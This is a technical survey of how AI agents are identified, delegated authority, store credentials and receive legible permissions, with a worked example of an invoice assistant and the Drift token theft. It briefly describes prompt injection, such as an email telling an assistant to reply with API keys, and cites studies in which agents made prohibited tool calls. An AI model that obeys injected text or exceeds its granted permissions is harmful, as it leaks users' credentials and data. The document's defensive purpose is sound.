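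Each token exchange also has to preserve key binding. *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens*, a note on a common format for actor claims, argues that key binding "makes actor identity verifiable, not just visible." If an authorization server accepts a key-bound token and issues an unbound one, the next service can't enforce the binding. The filing agent's new token should contain the fingerprint of the filing agent's key, since the assistant is no longer the caller.

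### Proposals for naming the agent

Several proposals build on these parts, and they differ mainly in who vouches for the delegation and where the evidence can travel.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tokens. A user ID token, the kind that login systems already issue, identifies Ana. An agent ID token identifies the assistant and can describe its capabilities and limitations. A delegation token, which Ana signs herself, links the two by including a reference to each, such as a hash. It also sets the limits and expiry of the assistant's authority.

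That signature would be stronger evidence than an authorization server's statement that Ana agreed. But few people have a signing key or know how to look after one. The assistant's vendor would probably keep Ana's key and sign when she clicked a button, so the signature would prove only that the vendor's system had used her key. South and colleagues present a design but do not test how people would use it.

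OpenID Connect for Agents, which Nagabhushanaradhya proposed in 2025, focuses on describing the agent. It would add standard claims for the agent's provider, model, version and instance, and a record of the delegation. A service could then refuse an outdated version, for example. However, a claim about the model is only as reliable as whoever makes it, and a service usually can't see which model generated a tool call.

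*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) is a draft in which the client sends Ana's browser to the authorization server with an extra parameter, `requested_actor`, which names the agent (`actor-finance-v1` in the draft's example). After she approves, the client must present a token belonging to that same agent to redeem the authorization code. The resulting access token identifies the user, the application and the agent separately, so a service can distinguish agents that share a client ID.

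The draft's description includes explicit consent, but its detailed rules let the authorization server decide whether to show a consent page and only recommend that the page name the agent. Both authors work for WSO2, the identity vendor that also employs Kalyanasundaram.

Transaction tokens are used after Ana's request reaches the storage company, where one save may pass through a gateway, a virus scanner, a search index and a database. The gateway exchanges Ana's access token for a transaction token, which lasts minutes at most, so that a compromised scanner never receives the access token and can't reuse it. According to Tulshibagwale and colleagues, the transaction token identifies the user and the workload that requested it, and contains a unique transaction number, the scope and, ideally, fixed details of the request. For Ana, those details might be the action "save" and the finance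 folder, so the database can detect whether a program along the way has changed the folder named in the request. Services outside the company's trust domain, the group of systems under its common security rules, must not accept the token.

The basic transaction token has no standard place for a chain of agents. Raut adds one, a claim called `agentic_ctx`. If both of Ana's agents worked inside the same company, it might contain:

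```
"act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" },
"agentic_ctx": {
  "originator":      { "id": "invoice-assistant" },
  "proximate_agent": { "id": "filing-agent" },
  "chain_metadata":  { "hop_count": 2 }
}
```

The originator is the agent that started the work, and the proximate agent is the latest one to obtain a token. A service could use these fields to allow a direct request from Ana but refuse the same request if it has passed through four agents. Nested `act` entries can't support such a policy, because RFC 8693 prohibits services from using earlier actors in access decisions. The claim can also record the lowest assurance level of any agent so far, so the narrowing rule applies to trust as well. But each organisation defines its own levels, so "low" at one company may be "medium" at another.

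Raut's draft also requires the common practice of keeping token handling away from the language model. The model must not be able to skip the code that obtains tokens or call it as a tool. An attacker who manipulates the model through a malicious email then cannot directly request a different token.

| Proposal | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, Jones and colleagues | User and actor in one token | Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
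| Three tokens, South and colleagues | The user's own signature on the delegation | Research proposal, 2025 |
| OpenID Connect for Agents | Standard claims describing the agent | Individual proposal, 2025 |
| On-behalf-of-user draft, Senarath and Dissanayaka | The agent's identity in the approval request | Expired 26 February 2026 |
| Transaction tokens, Tulshibagwale and colleagues | User and request details across internal services | Working-group consensus on the July 2026 revision; final review still to come |
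| Transaction tokens for agents, Raut | First agent, latest agent and number of steps | Individual draft, third revision, October 2026 |

Anyone may submit an individual draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. A company can still implement an expired draft, but a buyer can't count on other companies doing the same. Only token exchange is a published standard, and it leaves the most to local policy.

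### Agents from another organisation

The storage company in these examples runs `login.example`, so it trusts that server. Suppose Ana's assistant can't find the March invoice and asks the supplier's agent for a copy. The supplier has no account for Ana and no connection to her company's login system.

If the two companies have an agreement, they can chain their authorization servers as the enterprise extension to MCP does, with the supplier's server accepting a signed statement from Ana's company. IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) reported in June that the general standard for this had been approved and was awaiting publication. Chaining works only once the supplier has decided to trust signatures from Ana's company, and it doesn't guarantee that the supplier's token will name the assistant as well as Ana.

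Agents can also identify themselves to sites they have no prior relationship with by signing their web requests. The operator publishes a public key on its own domain, the agent signs selected parts of each request, and the receiving site fetches the key and checks the signature. An IETF working group, Web Bot Auth, has been drafting rules for this since 2025. As with Client ID Metadata Documents, trust depends on control of a domain. The supplier can confirm that a request comes from an agent run by `assistant-vendor.example`, but the signature doesn't identify Ana or show that she authorized the request. South thinks that without strong authentication of web agents, sites will block automated visitors altogether.

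Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents, uses a published agent card to list an agent's name, provider, skills, address and accepted login methods. The provider can sign the card. If the supplier publishes a signed card, Ana's assistant can check that nobody has altered it. The card identifies the agent receiving the request, not the caller, so the assistant must still authenticate by one of the listed methods. The signature also does not show whether the skills work as described.

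Verifiable credentials are signed statements that the holder keeps and presents. Ana's company could issue one stating that her assistant may request copies of invoices addressed to the company. The supplier would check the signature without contacting the company about each request, and the assistant could reveal that statement while withholding Ana's job title or department. South and colleagues value this privacy but warn that developers would have to rebuild functions that login systems already have, such as renewal, revocation and restricting a credential to one recipient. They favour putting a verifiable credential inside an ordinary agent ID token.

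A service that uses any of these methods still has to decide whom to trust. Even a valid signature from Ana's company is of little use to a supplier that has never heard of the company.

### What should an agent's identifier name?

Suppose the filing agent overwrites the original March invoice with a duplicate from February, and somebody asks which agent did it. The answer depends on what the identifier in the `act` claim refers to:

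- **A product**, such as `office-assistant`, leads to the vendor. The storage company can't block the faulty agent without blocking every customer who uses the product.
- **A deployment**, such as `company.example/filing-agent`, leads to the team that chose its instructions and tools. That team can correct them, and a block affects only that team's agent.
- **A session**, such as `sess-7f3a`, picks out the run that made the mistake and lets the company stop it without disturbing others. But the session may be over before anyone notices, and a session has no owner who can answer for it.
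- **A model version** helps if the fault lies in the model. Thousands of unrelated deployments may share that version, and most of them never touched the invoice.

If every log entry identifies the caller only as `office-assistant`, the vendor can blame the customer's instructions, the customer can blame the product, and neither can settle the dispute from the log. A deployment identifier with a named owner gives the first responsibility to someone who can act on it. The deployment is also the most practical level for permissions, because an administrator can grant `files:write` to a filing agent in advance but not to a session that doesn't exist yet.

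The deployment should therefore be the principal, with the session and model version recorded beside it. In Raut's draft, the agent's own infrastructure supplies the session identifiers with no independent check, and services must not use them to decide access. The identifiers exist so that the agent's owner can find the right run in its own records.

Researchers disagree about where to keep details that change, such as the software version. South and colleagues would allow a detailed description of the agent in its ID token. Raut would put only the identifier in the token and have services look up the rest, because the details in a token stay as they were when it was issued. Current details are better for deciding whether to allow a call, but they can be worse for accountability. If the company updates the filing agent in May, a lookup in June describes the new version, not the one that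 made the mistake in April. The lookup system would therefore need to keep a history of those details.

South's whitepaper points out that some agents also alternate between working for a person and working on their own. The deployment's identifier should stay the same in both cases. It would appear as the actor when the filing agent saves an invoice for Ana, and as the subject when the agent tidies the folder on its own at night.

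### No common format for the chain

RFC 8693 defines a format for delegation chains but sets few rules for what they must contain. It permits nested actors but doesn't require authorization servers to preserve them, so a server that drops the invoice assistant from the chain still follows the standard. It also doesn't specify whether an agent that exchanges its token twice should appear once or twice, so a service that counts steps could get different totals for the same work.

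The `act` claim has different meanings in RFC 8693 and Raut's draft. Under RFC 8693, the outermost actor is the agent making the current call. In Raut's draft, `act` never changes after the transaction begins, so it still identifies the invoice assistant after the filing agent has taken over. Software written for RFC 8693 would therefore attribute the filing agent's save to the invoice assistant. Raut's draft will also have to be reconciled with the July revision of the transaction token draft. In Raut's draft, the issuer replaces the token whenever an agent passes work on, but the July revision has services pass the token along unmodified.

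*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one structure for the `act` claim across several kinds of token, and a way to state what type of entity the actor is. A service could then tell whether an AI agent or a human administrator is acting for Ana, which an identifier alone doesn't reveal. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of rules for preserving, extending and checking a chain of actors. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining existing extensions for identity, consent and delegation. All three are drafts. Unless renewed, the McGuinness draft will expire on 1 November 2026 and the Prasad draft on 17 December 2026.

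One reason for the delay is that the parties want different amounts of disclosure. An investigator wants the full chain, but a company may not want its supplier to learn the names of its internal agents, and RFC 8693 recommends including as little personal information as necessary. Prasad and colleagues respond with six profiles, including full disclosure, partial disclosure and disclosure of the actor alone. These accommodate both sides, but two companies could adopt the same standard and still exchange chains with gaps.

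### Revocation along the chain

Suppose every access token in Ana's example lasts five minutes. At 10:00 the assistant gets a token that expires at 10:05. At 10:01 the filing agent exchanges it for one that expires at 10:06. At 10:02 Ana disconnects the assistant.

The authorization server can now refuse to renew or exchange the assistant's token. But the file server checks the filing agent's token by its signature and expiry time, so that token works until 10:06. If the filing agent exchanges it for another at 10:05, the new token could last until 10:10, eight minutes after Ana withdrew her permission. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one, and they let each implementation decide whether revoking one affects the other.

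An authorization server can limit the damage by never issuing a token that outlasts the one it replaces. Every token in Ana's chain would then expire by 10:05. Not all the drafts follow this rule, and a transaction token may outlive the access token behind it if the issuer's policy allows. The file server could instead check every token with the authorization server before accepting it. That adds a request to each call, and it helps only if the authorization server has recorded which token each one came from.

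Inside one company, the transaction number stays the same as the work moves between services, so the company could also have all of them refuse any request with that number. But the supplier's systems wouldn't recognise the number. If Ana's assistant has already obtained a token from the supplier's authorization server, disconnecting the assistant affects that token only if the two companies have arranged to send each other revocation notices. Otherwise the supplier will accept the token until it expires.

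## Where should an agent's credentials be kept?

Whichever procedure issues a credential, some program has to store it between calls. Ana's company could keep the credential for the finance folder in any of five places:

- a configuration file or an environment variable, which is a named setting that a program reads when it starts
- the model's context, meaning the text that the language model receives
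- the tool server that calls the storage company
- a vault, which stores secrets and gives the agent only an opaque handle, a reference such as `cred-41` that is not itself a credential
- a gateway, which receives the agent's requests, checks each one and then attaches the credential

| Location | Who can read the credential | What a compromise exposes | How to revoke access | Whom the storage company sees |
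|---|---|---|---|---|
| File or environment variable | Programs running under Ana's account, and sometimes other users | Everything the credential permits | Cancel it at the storage company and replace every copy | The key's owner, often Ana |
| Model's context | The application, the model's provider and anyone with the logs | Everything the credential permits, plus the conversation | The same, once someone notices | The key's owner |
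| Tool server | The server and its operator | The credentials of every connected user | Cancel one user's token, or all the server's tokens | The server, or Ana through the server |
| Vault with handles | The vault, its administrators and the program that redeems handles | From the agent, use of its handles; from the vault, every secret | Disable the handle, and replace the secret if it may have leaked | The owner of the stored secret |
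| Gateway | The gateway and its operator | From the agent, any request that passes the checks; from the gateway, every credential and request | Block the agent at the gateway | Usually the gateway |

### Keys in files

*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, an April 2025 post by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that many MCP programs store long-lived API keys in plain text. The official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took their keys from command-line arguments or environment variables, which host applications often filled from a configuration file. On macOS, Claude Desktop's configuration file had the permissions `-rw-r--r--`, so any user on the machine could read it.

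Another user of the same computer would also need access to the folders that contain the file, so these permissions alone don't prove that a colleague could open it. Malware is the greater danger, because a program that Ana runs by mistake can normally read whatever she can, however tight the file's permissions are. Backup software may also copy the file to a cloud account she has forgotten about.

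A community-built server for Figma, a design tool, saved the user's token in a file that, under some system settings, other users could change as well as read. An attacker could replace the token with one for their own account, and the victim would then save confidential designs to the attacker's account.

Two months later, in *Threat Research*, a report for Okta, Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) found the same permissions on the default configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Visual Studio Code. They also found that running a server in a container, an isolated package for software, didn't hide its key, because the standard `docker inspect` command displays the container's environment variables. Some configurations couldn't fetch a key from a secure store and worked only if the file contained it in plain text.

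Some products had adopted better methods by then. Auth0's MCP server kept credentials in the macOS Keychain, the operating system's encrypted store, and deleted them when the administrator signed out. Atlassian's official remote server accepted only OAuth, so the user's configuration file needed only the server's address. Trail of Bits had recommended both approaches.

These were fixes to particular products, and Okta's check is now more than fifteen months old, so it doesn't show which file permissions current releases use. Under the MCP rules, local servers should still take credentials from the environment. The host could read the key from the Keychain and pass it to the server at launch, so this doesn't require a plain-text file. But any program that can inspect the server's environment could still read the key.

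### Keys in the conversation

An application can keep credentials away from the model, but users may type them into the chat anyway. Trail of Bits found that one product, Superargs, was built to let users do this and have the model pass the key to the server that needed it. Two coding assistants, Cursor and Windsurf, stored conversation logs with the same loose file permissions as Claude Desktop's configuration file, so a key that a user typed once could remain on disk long after the task ended.

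The context also contains material from outsiders. An agent may treat text in that material as instructions, which is called prompt injection. For example, a supplier's email might tell the assistant to reply with any API keys it knows. If the key is in the context, the model can copy it into a tool call without breaking into anything.

Cancelling the key makes every copy useless, but someone has to notice the leak first. This arrangement is the weakest of the five because it gives the key to the component that outsiders can influence most easily.

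### Tokens in a tool server

Storing the credential on a remote tool server keeps it off Ana's laptop. This arrangement is common because MCP forbids passing the client's token to another service. An assistant's vendor can also hold credentials. Winterford and colleagues describe customers uploading passwords and API keys to Microsoft so that its Security Copilot could call other companies' security products.

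The server must then use the right credential for each caller. Suppose the file server gets this wrong:

1. Ana connects and signs in to the storage company. The file server saves the resulting token and records that it is now authorized.
2. Another program, run by someone else, sends the file server a request to read an invoice.
3. The file server finds that it is already authorized and uses Ana's token without checking who sent the request.

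The second caller reads Ana's invoice without having her token. The storage company receives a valid token, so it allows the access, and its log attributes the access to Ana or to the file server. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. It is a form of the confused-deputy problem.

To measure it, the researchers built a program called MCPAuthChecker and ran it on 6,137 MCP server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The program finds the point where a tool call starts running the server's code, then follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or running a command. It looks for an authorization check that applies to the current call. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program starts the server and tests whether a call succeeds.

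Huang and colleagues classified 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as vulnerable. Adding up their results by category gives this breakdown:

| Weakness | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result saved for later calls | 242 |
| Checks that rely on state in memory or cover only some calls | 1,639 |

The rows total more than 2,846, so some servers must appear in more than one row. The breakdown covers only about 5,400 of the 6,137 servers, and nearly 53% of those it covers are vulnerable.

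The mistake in Ana's example, where a server saves one caller's authorization and reuses it for others, best matches the second row, which has the fewest servers. Together, the second and third rows contain at most 1,881 servers, about a third of those in the breakdown. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most MCP servers rely on persistent authorization. A server with no check at all is also dangerous, but its fault is simpler.

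The 46.4% figure doesn't show how many servers an outsider could attack, either. An attacker must be able to send requests to the server, and a local server that Ana's assistant launches over stdio normally receives messages only from that assistant. MCPAuthChecker connects to local and remote servers through the same proxy, and the results don't separate them. The researchers analysed published code and tested it on their own machines rather than measuring servers in actual use. In a check on 100 projects, MCPAuthChecker's authorization detection also missed 8% to 10% of the cases it should have found.

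Popular servers were not necessarily safe. In the breakdown, only 23 of the 66 servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars passed. In a separate review of 87 MCP projects with at least 1,000 stars, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Other people had already reported two of the flaws, and one project had fixed its flaw in its latest release. The remaining five were still going through disclosure when the paper appeared in March 2026.

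The paper proposes creating a separate session when each client connects and tying the stored token to that session. This design depends on an opening handshake that the July 2026 revision of MCP removed. The sample code also identifies the client by comparing a stored ID with a name that the caller supplies, and any program can supply that name. Under the current rules, the file server should verify the token on every request and select the storage credential for the user and client that the token identifies. When Ben makes a request, the server would then find either Ben's credential or none.

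### The Salesloft Drift theft

A server that separates its users correctly still holds all their tokens. Salesloft, a sales software company, ran a website chatbot called Drift that connected to customers' Salesforce accounts, which held sales and support records. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company said attackers got into its GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attackers later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

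*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), Google's account of its investigation, reports that attackers exported data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August. The attackers used valid tokens and did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Google later confirmed that on 9 August they had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to access a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. On 28 August, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

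The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which used Drift, published a timeline of its breach (Cloudflare, 2025). The attackers entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying the data and the system's limits. On 17 August they exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare searched that text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. It found no sign of misuse but replaced them all. The stolen credentials had exposed others that people had left in ordinary text, as a user might leave a key in a chat.

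Salesforce recorded the thief's activity as the Drift integration's because the stolen tokens identified that integration. Larsen and colleagues told customers to review the "Drift connection user" and look for particular network addresses and program names. Investigators had to use these connection details to tell the thief from the chatbot, since both used the same identity.

Central storage did help with revocation. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's access and refresh tokens, which disconnected all Drift customers from Salesforce at once. But this was twelve days after the thefts began. In a notice that day, customers were asked to reconnect Drift but, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported, weren't told that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare heard from the two companies on 23 August, six days after the export.

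Attackers also targeted Okta. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how they tried to use a valid Drift token on its Salesforce account but failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. According to CyberScoop, many companies lack such restrictions for API calls because they take a lot of manual work and require information from every supplier involved.

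Okta, which sells support for key-bound tokens, argues that such tokens would also have prevented reuse. That is true only if the attackers couldn't also get the private keys. They had been inside Drift's cloud environment, so a key stored there beside its token might have offered little protection.

None of these accounts attributes the incident to the chatbot's language model. The case is relevant to agents because an agent's tool server or gateway may hold the same kind of tokens for just as many customers. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (November 2025) reported a similar compromise of another supplier that companies had connected to their business software.

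### What a handle protects

With a vault, Ana's agent can use a credential without receiving it. The agent sends its request with the handle `cred-41` to a small program called a broker. The broker checks with the vault that this agent may use `cred-41`, puts the real credential into the request and sends it to the storage company. Only the response goes back to the agent.

An attacker who takes over the agent can still make calls through the broker, but can't take the credential and use it later. The broker must also set the destination for each handle. If the agent could choose the address, the attacker could have the broker send the credential to their own server.

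This protection depends on the broker. If the agent's program fetches the secret from the vault and makes the call itself, the secret is in that program's memory, where malware may be able to copy it. The vault still encrypts its stored copy and records who fetched the secret, but it can't control what happens to the secret after that.

The agent also needs a way to prove its identity to the vault. If it uses a long-lived key from a configuration file, attackers can steal that key instead. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating the identity a program starts with from its authority to act, and granting that authority only after checking the user, the policy and the proposed call. Workload identity can provide the starting identity. Otsuka and colleagues note that HashiCorp's secrets manager, Vault, added built-in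 support for workload identity through SPIFFE in version 1.21.

Disabling `cred-41` stops the agent's next call without affecting other agents that use the same secret. The secret still works at the storage company, so anyone with an old copy can keep using it. The storage company also can't tell agents apart if their handles all lead to the same API key, so only the vault's and broker's records would show which agent made a particular call.

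### What a gateway can check

A vault controls whether an agent may use a credential. A gateway also checks the request. For example, it could let the filing agent save at most twenty files an hour in the finance folder and block every deletion, even if the stored credential permits far more. This is useful when the storage company offers only broad permissions. Surapani and colleagues argue that the right time to decide is when the agent calls the tool, because the identity, the requested action and the policy are all available then. They review 89 sources but don't test a gateway, and they list enforcement at the time of the call among the main unresolved problems.

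The gateway can check only the requests that pass through it. If an old API key remains in a file on the agent's machine, the agent can call the storage company directly. Ana's company should cancel such keys and, where the storage company allows it, restrict the gateway's credential to the gateway's network address. The same restriction protected Okta, and it would make a stolen copy of the credential much harder to use from elsewhere.

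By default, the storage company sees the gateway as the caller. If it notices a hundred suspicious changes, it may have to block the gateway and stop all of the customer's agents, because it can't tell which one was responsible. The gateway can avoid this by getting a token that names both Ana and the agent, if the storage company supports such tokens. If the storage company accepts only API keys, the customer can give each agent its own key and keep the keys in the gateway. Either approach lets the storage company's records distinguish the agents without relying on the gateway's log, which an attacker who controlled the gateway might alter.

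### Is one control point worth the risk?

If keys are scattered across laptops, one theft may expose only one person's access, but the company can't easily list the keys or tell which agents use them. Surapani and colleagues call agents that an organisation hasn't registered "shadow agents", and warn that a service may receive only a generic key when such an agent calls it. A gateway lets the company find its agents, watch their requests and cut them off from one place, but it also puts their credentials where an attacker can find them together, as Drift did with those of hundreds of companies.

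A company with many agents should probably accept the risk of using a central gateway, provided that it limits what the gateway stores. The gateway could obtain a token for each task that expires in minutes, so a copied token would soon stop working. An attacker who controlled the gateway could still request new tokens, but separate gateways for finance and sales would limit the damage. An employee with one agent gains much less from a gateway. The operating system's encrypted store and a credential that covers only the finance folder may be enough for her, and she would have no extra system to secure.

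An outage at the gateway would stop every agent that depends on it. Staff with urgent invoices may then ask for a direct key to the storage company. That key needs an owner and an early expiry date, or it will still be in somebody's configuration file long after the gateway recovers.

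## What makes a permission legible?

Moving a credential into a vault or behind a gateway doesn't tell Ana what it permits. For that, the permission itself has to be legible. Four criteria make legibility testable, even for an outsider with only a trial account:

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| The stated permission matches what the service enforces | Attempt calls just inside and just outside it, such as a save to the folder next to finance |
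| It names the action, object, limit and expiry | Show a reader only the permission and ask for all four |
| Someone can list every permission the agent holds | Grant several at different services and check that the list contains them all |
| A program can compare two versions | Change one detail and check that the comparison shows which calls became possible or impossible |

Real products have failed the first test. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested from other services with the permissions their tools needed, and found that six connectors requested too much. ChatGPT's interface presented its Gmail connector as read-only, but the connector's permissions also let it change and delete mail. Those permissions covered 50 Gmail operations, when a set covering 32 would have been enough. The vendors may have changed these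 connectors since the study appeared in December 2025.

An instruction in the agent's prompt also fails the test if nothing else enforces it. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made prohibited calls in over 98% of threat scenarios when it had no policy to follow, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its prompt. Because the instruction reduced prohibited calls without eliminating them, an auditor could not treat it as a limit on what the agent can do.

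### One task, five forms

Suppose Ana's mailbox holds 12,000 messages. Three came from the supplier in March, and one of those has the invoice attached. Her file store holds 8,000 files in 40 folders, including the finance folder. To do the task, the assistant must read one message and create one file. This is what five forms of permission would let it reach beyond that:

| Form | Other messages it can read | Existing files it can overwrite | Other folders it can save to | Other file operations |
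|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad scopes | 11,999 | 8,000 | 39 | Move, share |
| List of allowed tools | 11,999 | 8,000 | 39 | None |
| Structured request (RFC 9396) | 2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Cedar rules | 2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Capability token | 2 | 0 | 0 | None |

The last three rows are the same because all three forms can express the same limits. The forms differ in who can read, list and compare the permissions.

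The assistant holds two broad scopes, `mail:read` and `files:write`. At this storage company, `files:write` covers three tools: `save_file`, `move_file` and `share_file`. The scopes roughly indicate which actions are allowed, but not which files or messages they apply to or what limits they have. The expiry is set on the token, not on the scopes, and a refresh token can extend access beyond it.

With **a list of allowed tools**, the host lets the assistant call only `search_mail`, `read_message` and `save_file`. The assistant can no longer move or share files, but the list doesn't restrict the arguments to each call, so it can still read any message and overwrite any file. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three widely used agent toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three restrict which tools the model can call, but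 the audit found no check on whether each call is authorized. If only the host enforces the list, the token's permissions don't change, so someone who steals the token could still use it to move and share files.

**A structured request.** Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, let a client describe the access it wants in JSON, a common format for structured data. Developers usually call the standard RFC 9396. If one authorization server covers both of Ana's services, her assistant could ask for this:

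```
"authorization_details": [
  { "type": "https://mail.example/messages",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "sender": "billing@supplier.example",
    "received": "2026-03",
    "expires": "2026-04-01T10:05:00Z" },
  { "type": "https://files.example/files",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "identifier": "/finance",
    "max_files": 1,
    "expires": "2026-04-01T10:05:00Z" }
]
```

Only the `type` field is required. The standard defines five optional common fields, including `actions` and `identifier`, but none for a quantity or an end date, so the two services in this example had to define `max_files` and `expires` themselves. The authorization server must reject any field it doesn't recognise, so a client that misspells `max_files` gets an error rather than a permission without a limit.

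The two objects need to stay separate because a single object grants every combination of the values it lists. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, one object lists the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `contacts` and `photos`, which grants all four combinations. A client that needs only to read contacts and write photos must send two objects.

Ana could also choose the folder on the approval page, and the server would add her choice to the permission. The server must return the details it granted, and the standard recommends putting them in the token if the token is a JWT. An auditor could then read the limits in a copy of the token's contents.

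However, each company defines its own types and decides how its approval page describes them. Zehavi (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that RFC 9396 gives clients no way to discover what a type requires, and proposes one. Until services adopt something like it, a developer has to read a new storage company's documentation before an assistant can work with that company.

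**A policy language.** Cedar is an open language for access rules, created at Amazon Web Services. The file half of Ana's permission might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-assistant",
  action == Action::"createFile",
  resource == Folder::"finance"
) when {
  context.filesCreated < 1 &&
  context.now < datetime("2026-04-01T10:05:00Z")
};
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule. Cedar doesn't count files, so the file server has to supply `filesCreated` with each request. If the server always sends zero, the rule looks strict but enforces no limit. A company that keeps its rules in one place can list every rule that applies to the assistant, which is harder with tokens spread across services. But Zhu and colleagues warn that writing the rules takes considerable expertise.

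**A capability token.** Macaroons are tokens that contain their own restrictions. They use HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key:

```
s0 = HMAC(file server's key, token ID)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = create")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "folder = /finance")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 2026-04-01T10:05Z")
```

The token contains its ID, the three restrictions and `s3`. The file server knows the key, so it can recompute the chain and then check each restriction. To remove the time limit, an attacker would need `s2`, which nobody can work out from `s3`.

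The assistant needs only `s3` to add a restriction. It could add `name = march-invoice.pdf` and pass the token to the filing agent without contacting the authorization server. This token can't give the filing agent authority that the assistant lacked, whereas in token exchange the authorization server's policy determines whether a new token can. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without holding the key that creates new ones. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. The host sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any outside text, and sub-agents derive their permissions from that maximum.

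Capability tokens do less well on the third criterion. Any holder can make a narrower copy offline, so the company has no complete list of the tokens in use. It can list the tokens it issued, and no copy allows more than the token it was made from.

The counts in the table are correct only if searches obey the same limits. If `search_mail` shows the subject and first line of every message, the assistant can learn something from all 12,000. Nobody can name the right message in advance, because finding it is part of the task. Once the assistant has found it, the permission could be narrowed to that message, excluding the two extra ones.

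### Which of two permissions is smaller?

A reviewer who approved a permission in April needs to know whether May's version allows more, but RFC 9396 provides no standard way to tell. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn against simply comparing the JSON, because each service decides what its fields mean. For example, `write` may include `read` at one service but not at another. Ana's request would allow more if its `max_files` line were deleted, even though the text would be shorter.

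Software can compare two sets of permissions when they are written in a language with fixed rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes rules about tool names and arguments for each task and revises them as the agent learns more. Before a revision takes effect, a solver (a program that settles logical questions) determines whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones didn't. The system automatically applies revisions that only narrow the permissions and requests approval for any that widen them.

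Sometimes two permissions both cover a task and neither is smaller than the other. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, counted one grant as smaller than another if the operations it allows are a subset of the other's. Xu used Microsoft's and Google's tables of the operations each permission allows to find the smallest grants that would cover each of several thousand tasks. There were at least two minimal grants, each allowing something the other didn't, for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's own resource groupings and about 30% of those for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data.

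For example, a program that reads project details in Google's BigQuery database service can use either of two minimal permissions:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Of those, operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

A company worried about damage might choose the second permission, while one worried about disclosure might choose the first. A single privilege score would hide that choice. Microsoft publishes such a score, from 1 to 4. In the two main authorization modes, it gave the same level to 67% and 74% of the pairs in which neither permission was clearly smaller. In one pair at level 4, one permission reached 355 endpoints (the addresses at which a service accepts requests) and the other reached 11. But the score also tied 61% of the pairs in which one permission was clearly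 smaller, so a large part of the problem is that four levels are too few.

Xu's tasks come from the vendors' tables rather than from agents at work, so an agent may meet these ties more or less often than the percentages suggest. Whatever the rate, an approval page could show how many operations each workable permission reaches and let the approver choose. Xu tested the effect of showing this number on six AI models, but not on people. The models picked the permission with the fewest operations in 55% of choices when they saw only the permissions' names, and in 80% when they also saw the number of operations.

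### Can agents still do their work?

A permission that allows nothing would pass all four tests, so experiments on least privilege have to measure completed tasks as well as blocked attacks. Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some of the material the agents read contains planted instructions. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

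An older defence gives the agent only the tools that its task seems to need. In the same tests, it failed more tasks and let more attacks through than Progent did, because it could only allow a tool completely or remove it. This is good evidence that permissions should include a tool's arguments, as only the last three forms of Ana's permission do.

These figures overstate what Progent would add to a newer model. Without a defence, only 6.8% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. The researchers let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools without a task-specific rule, which probably helped the agents finish their work.

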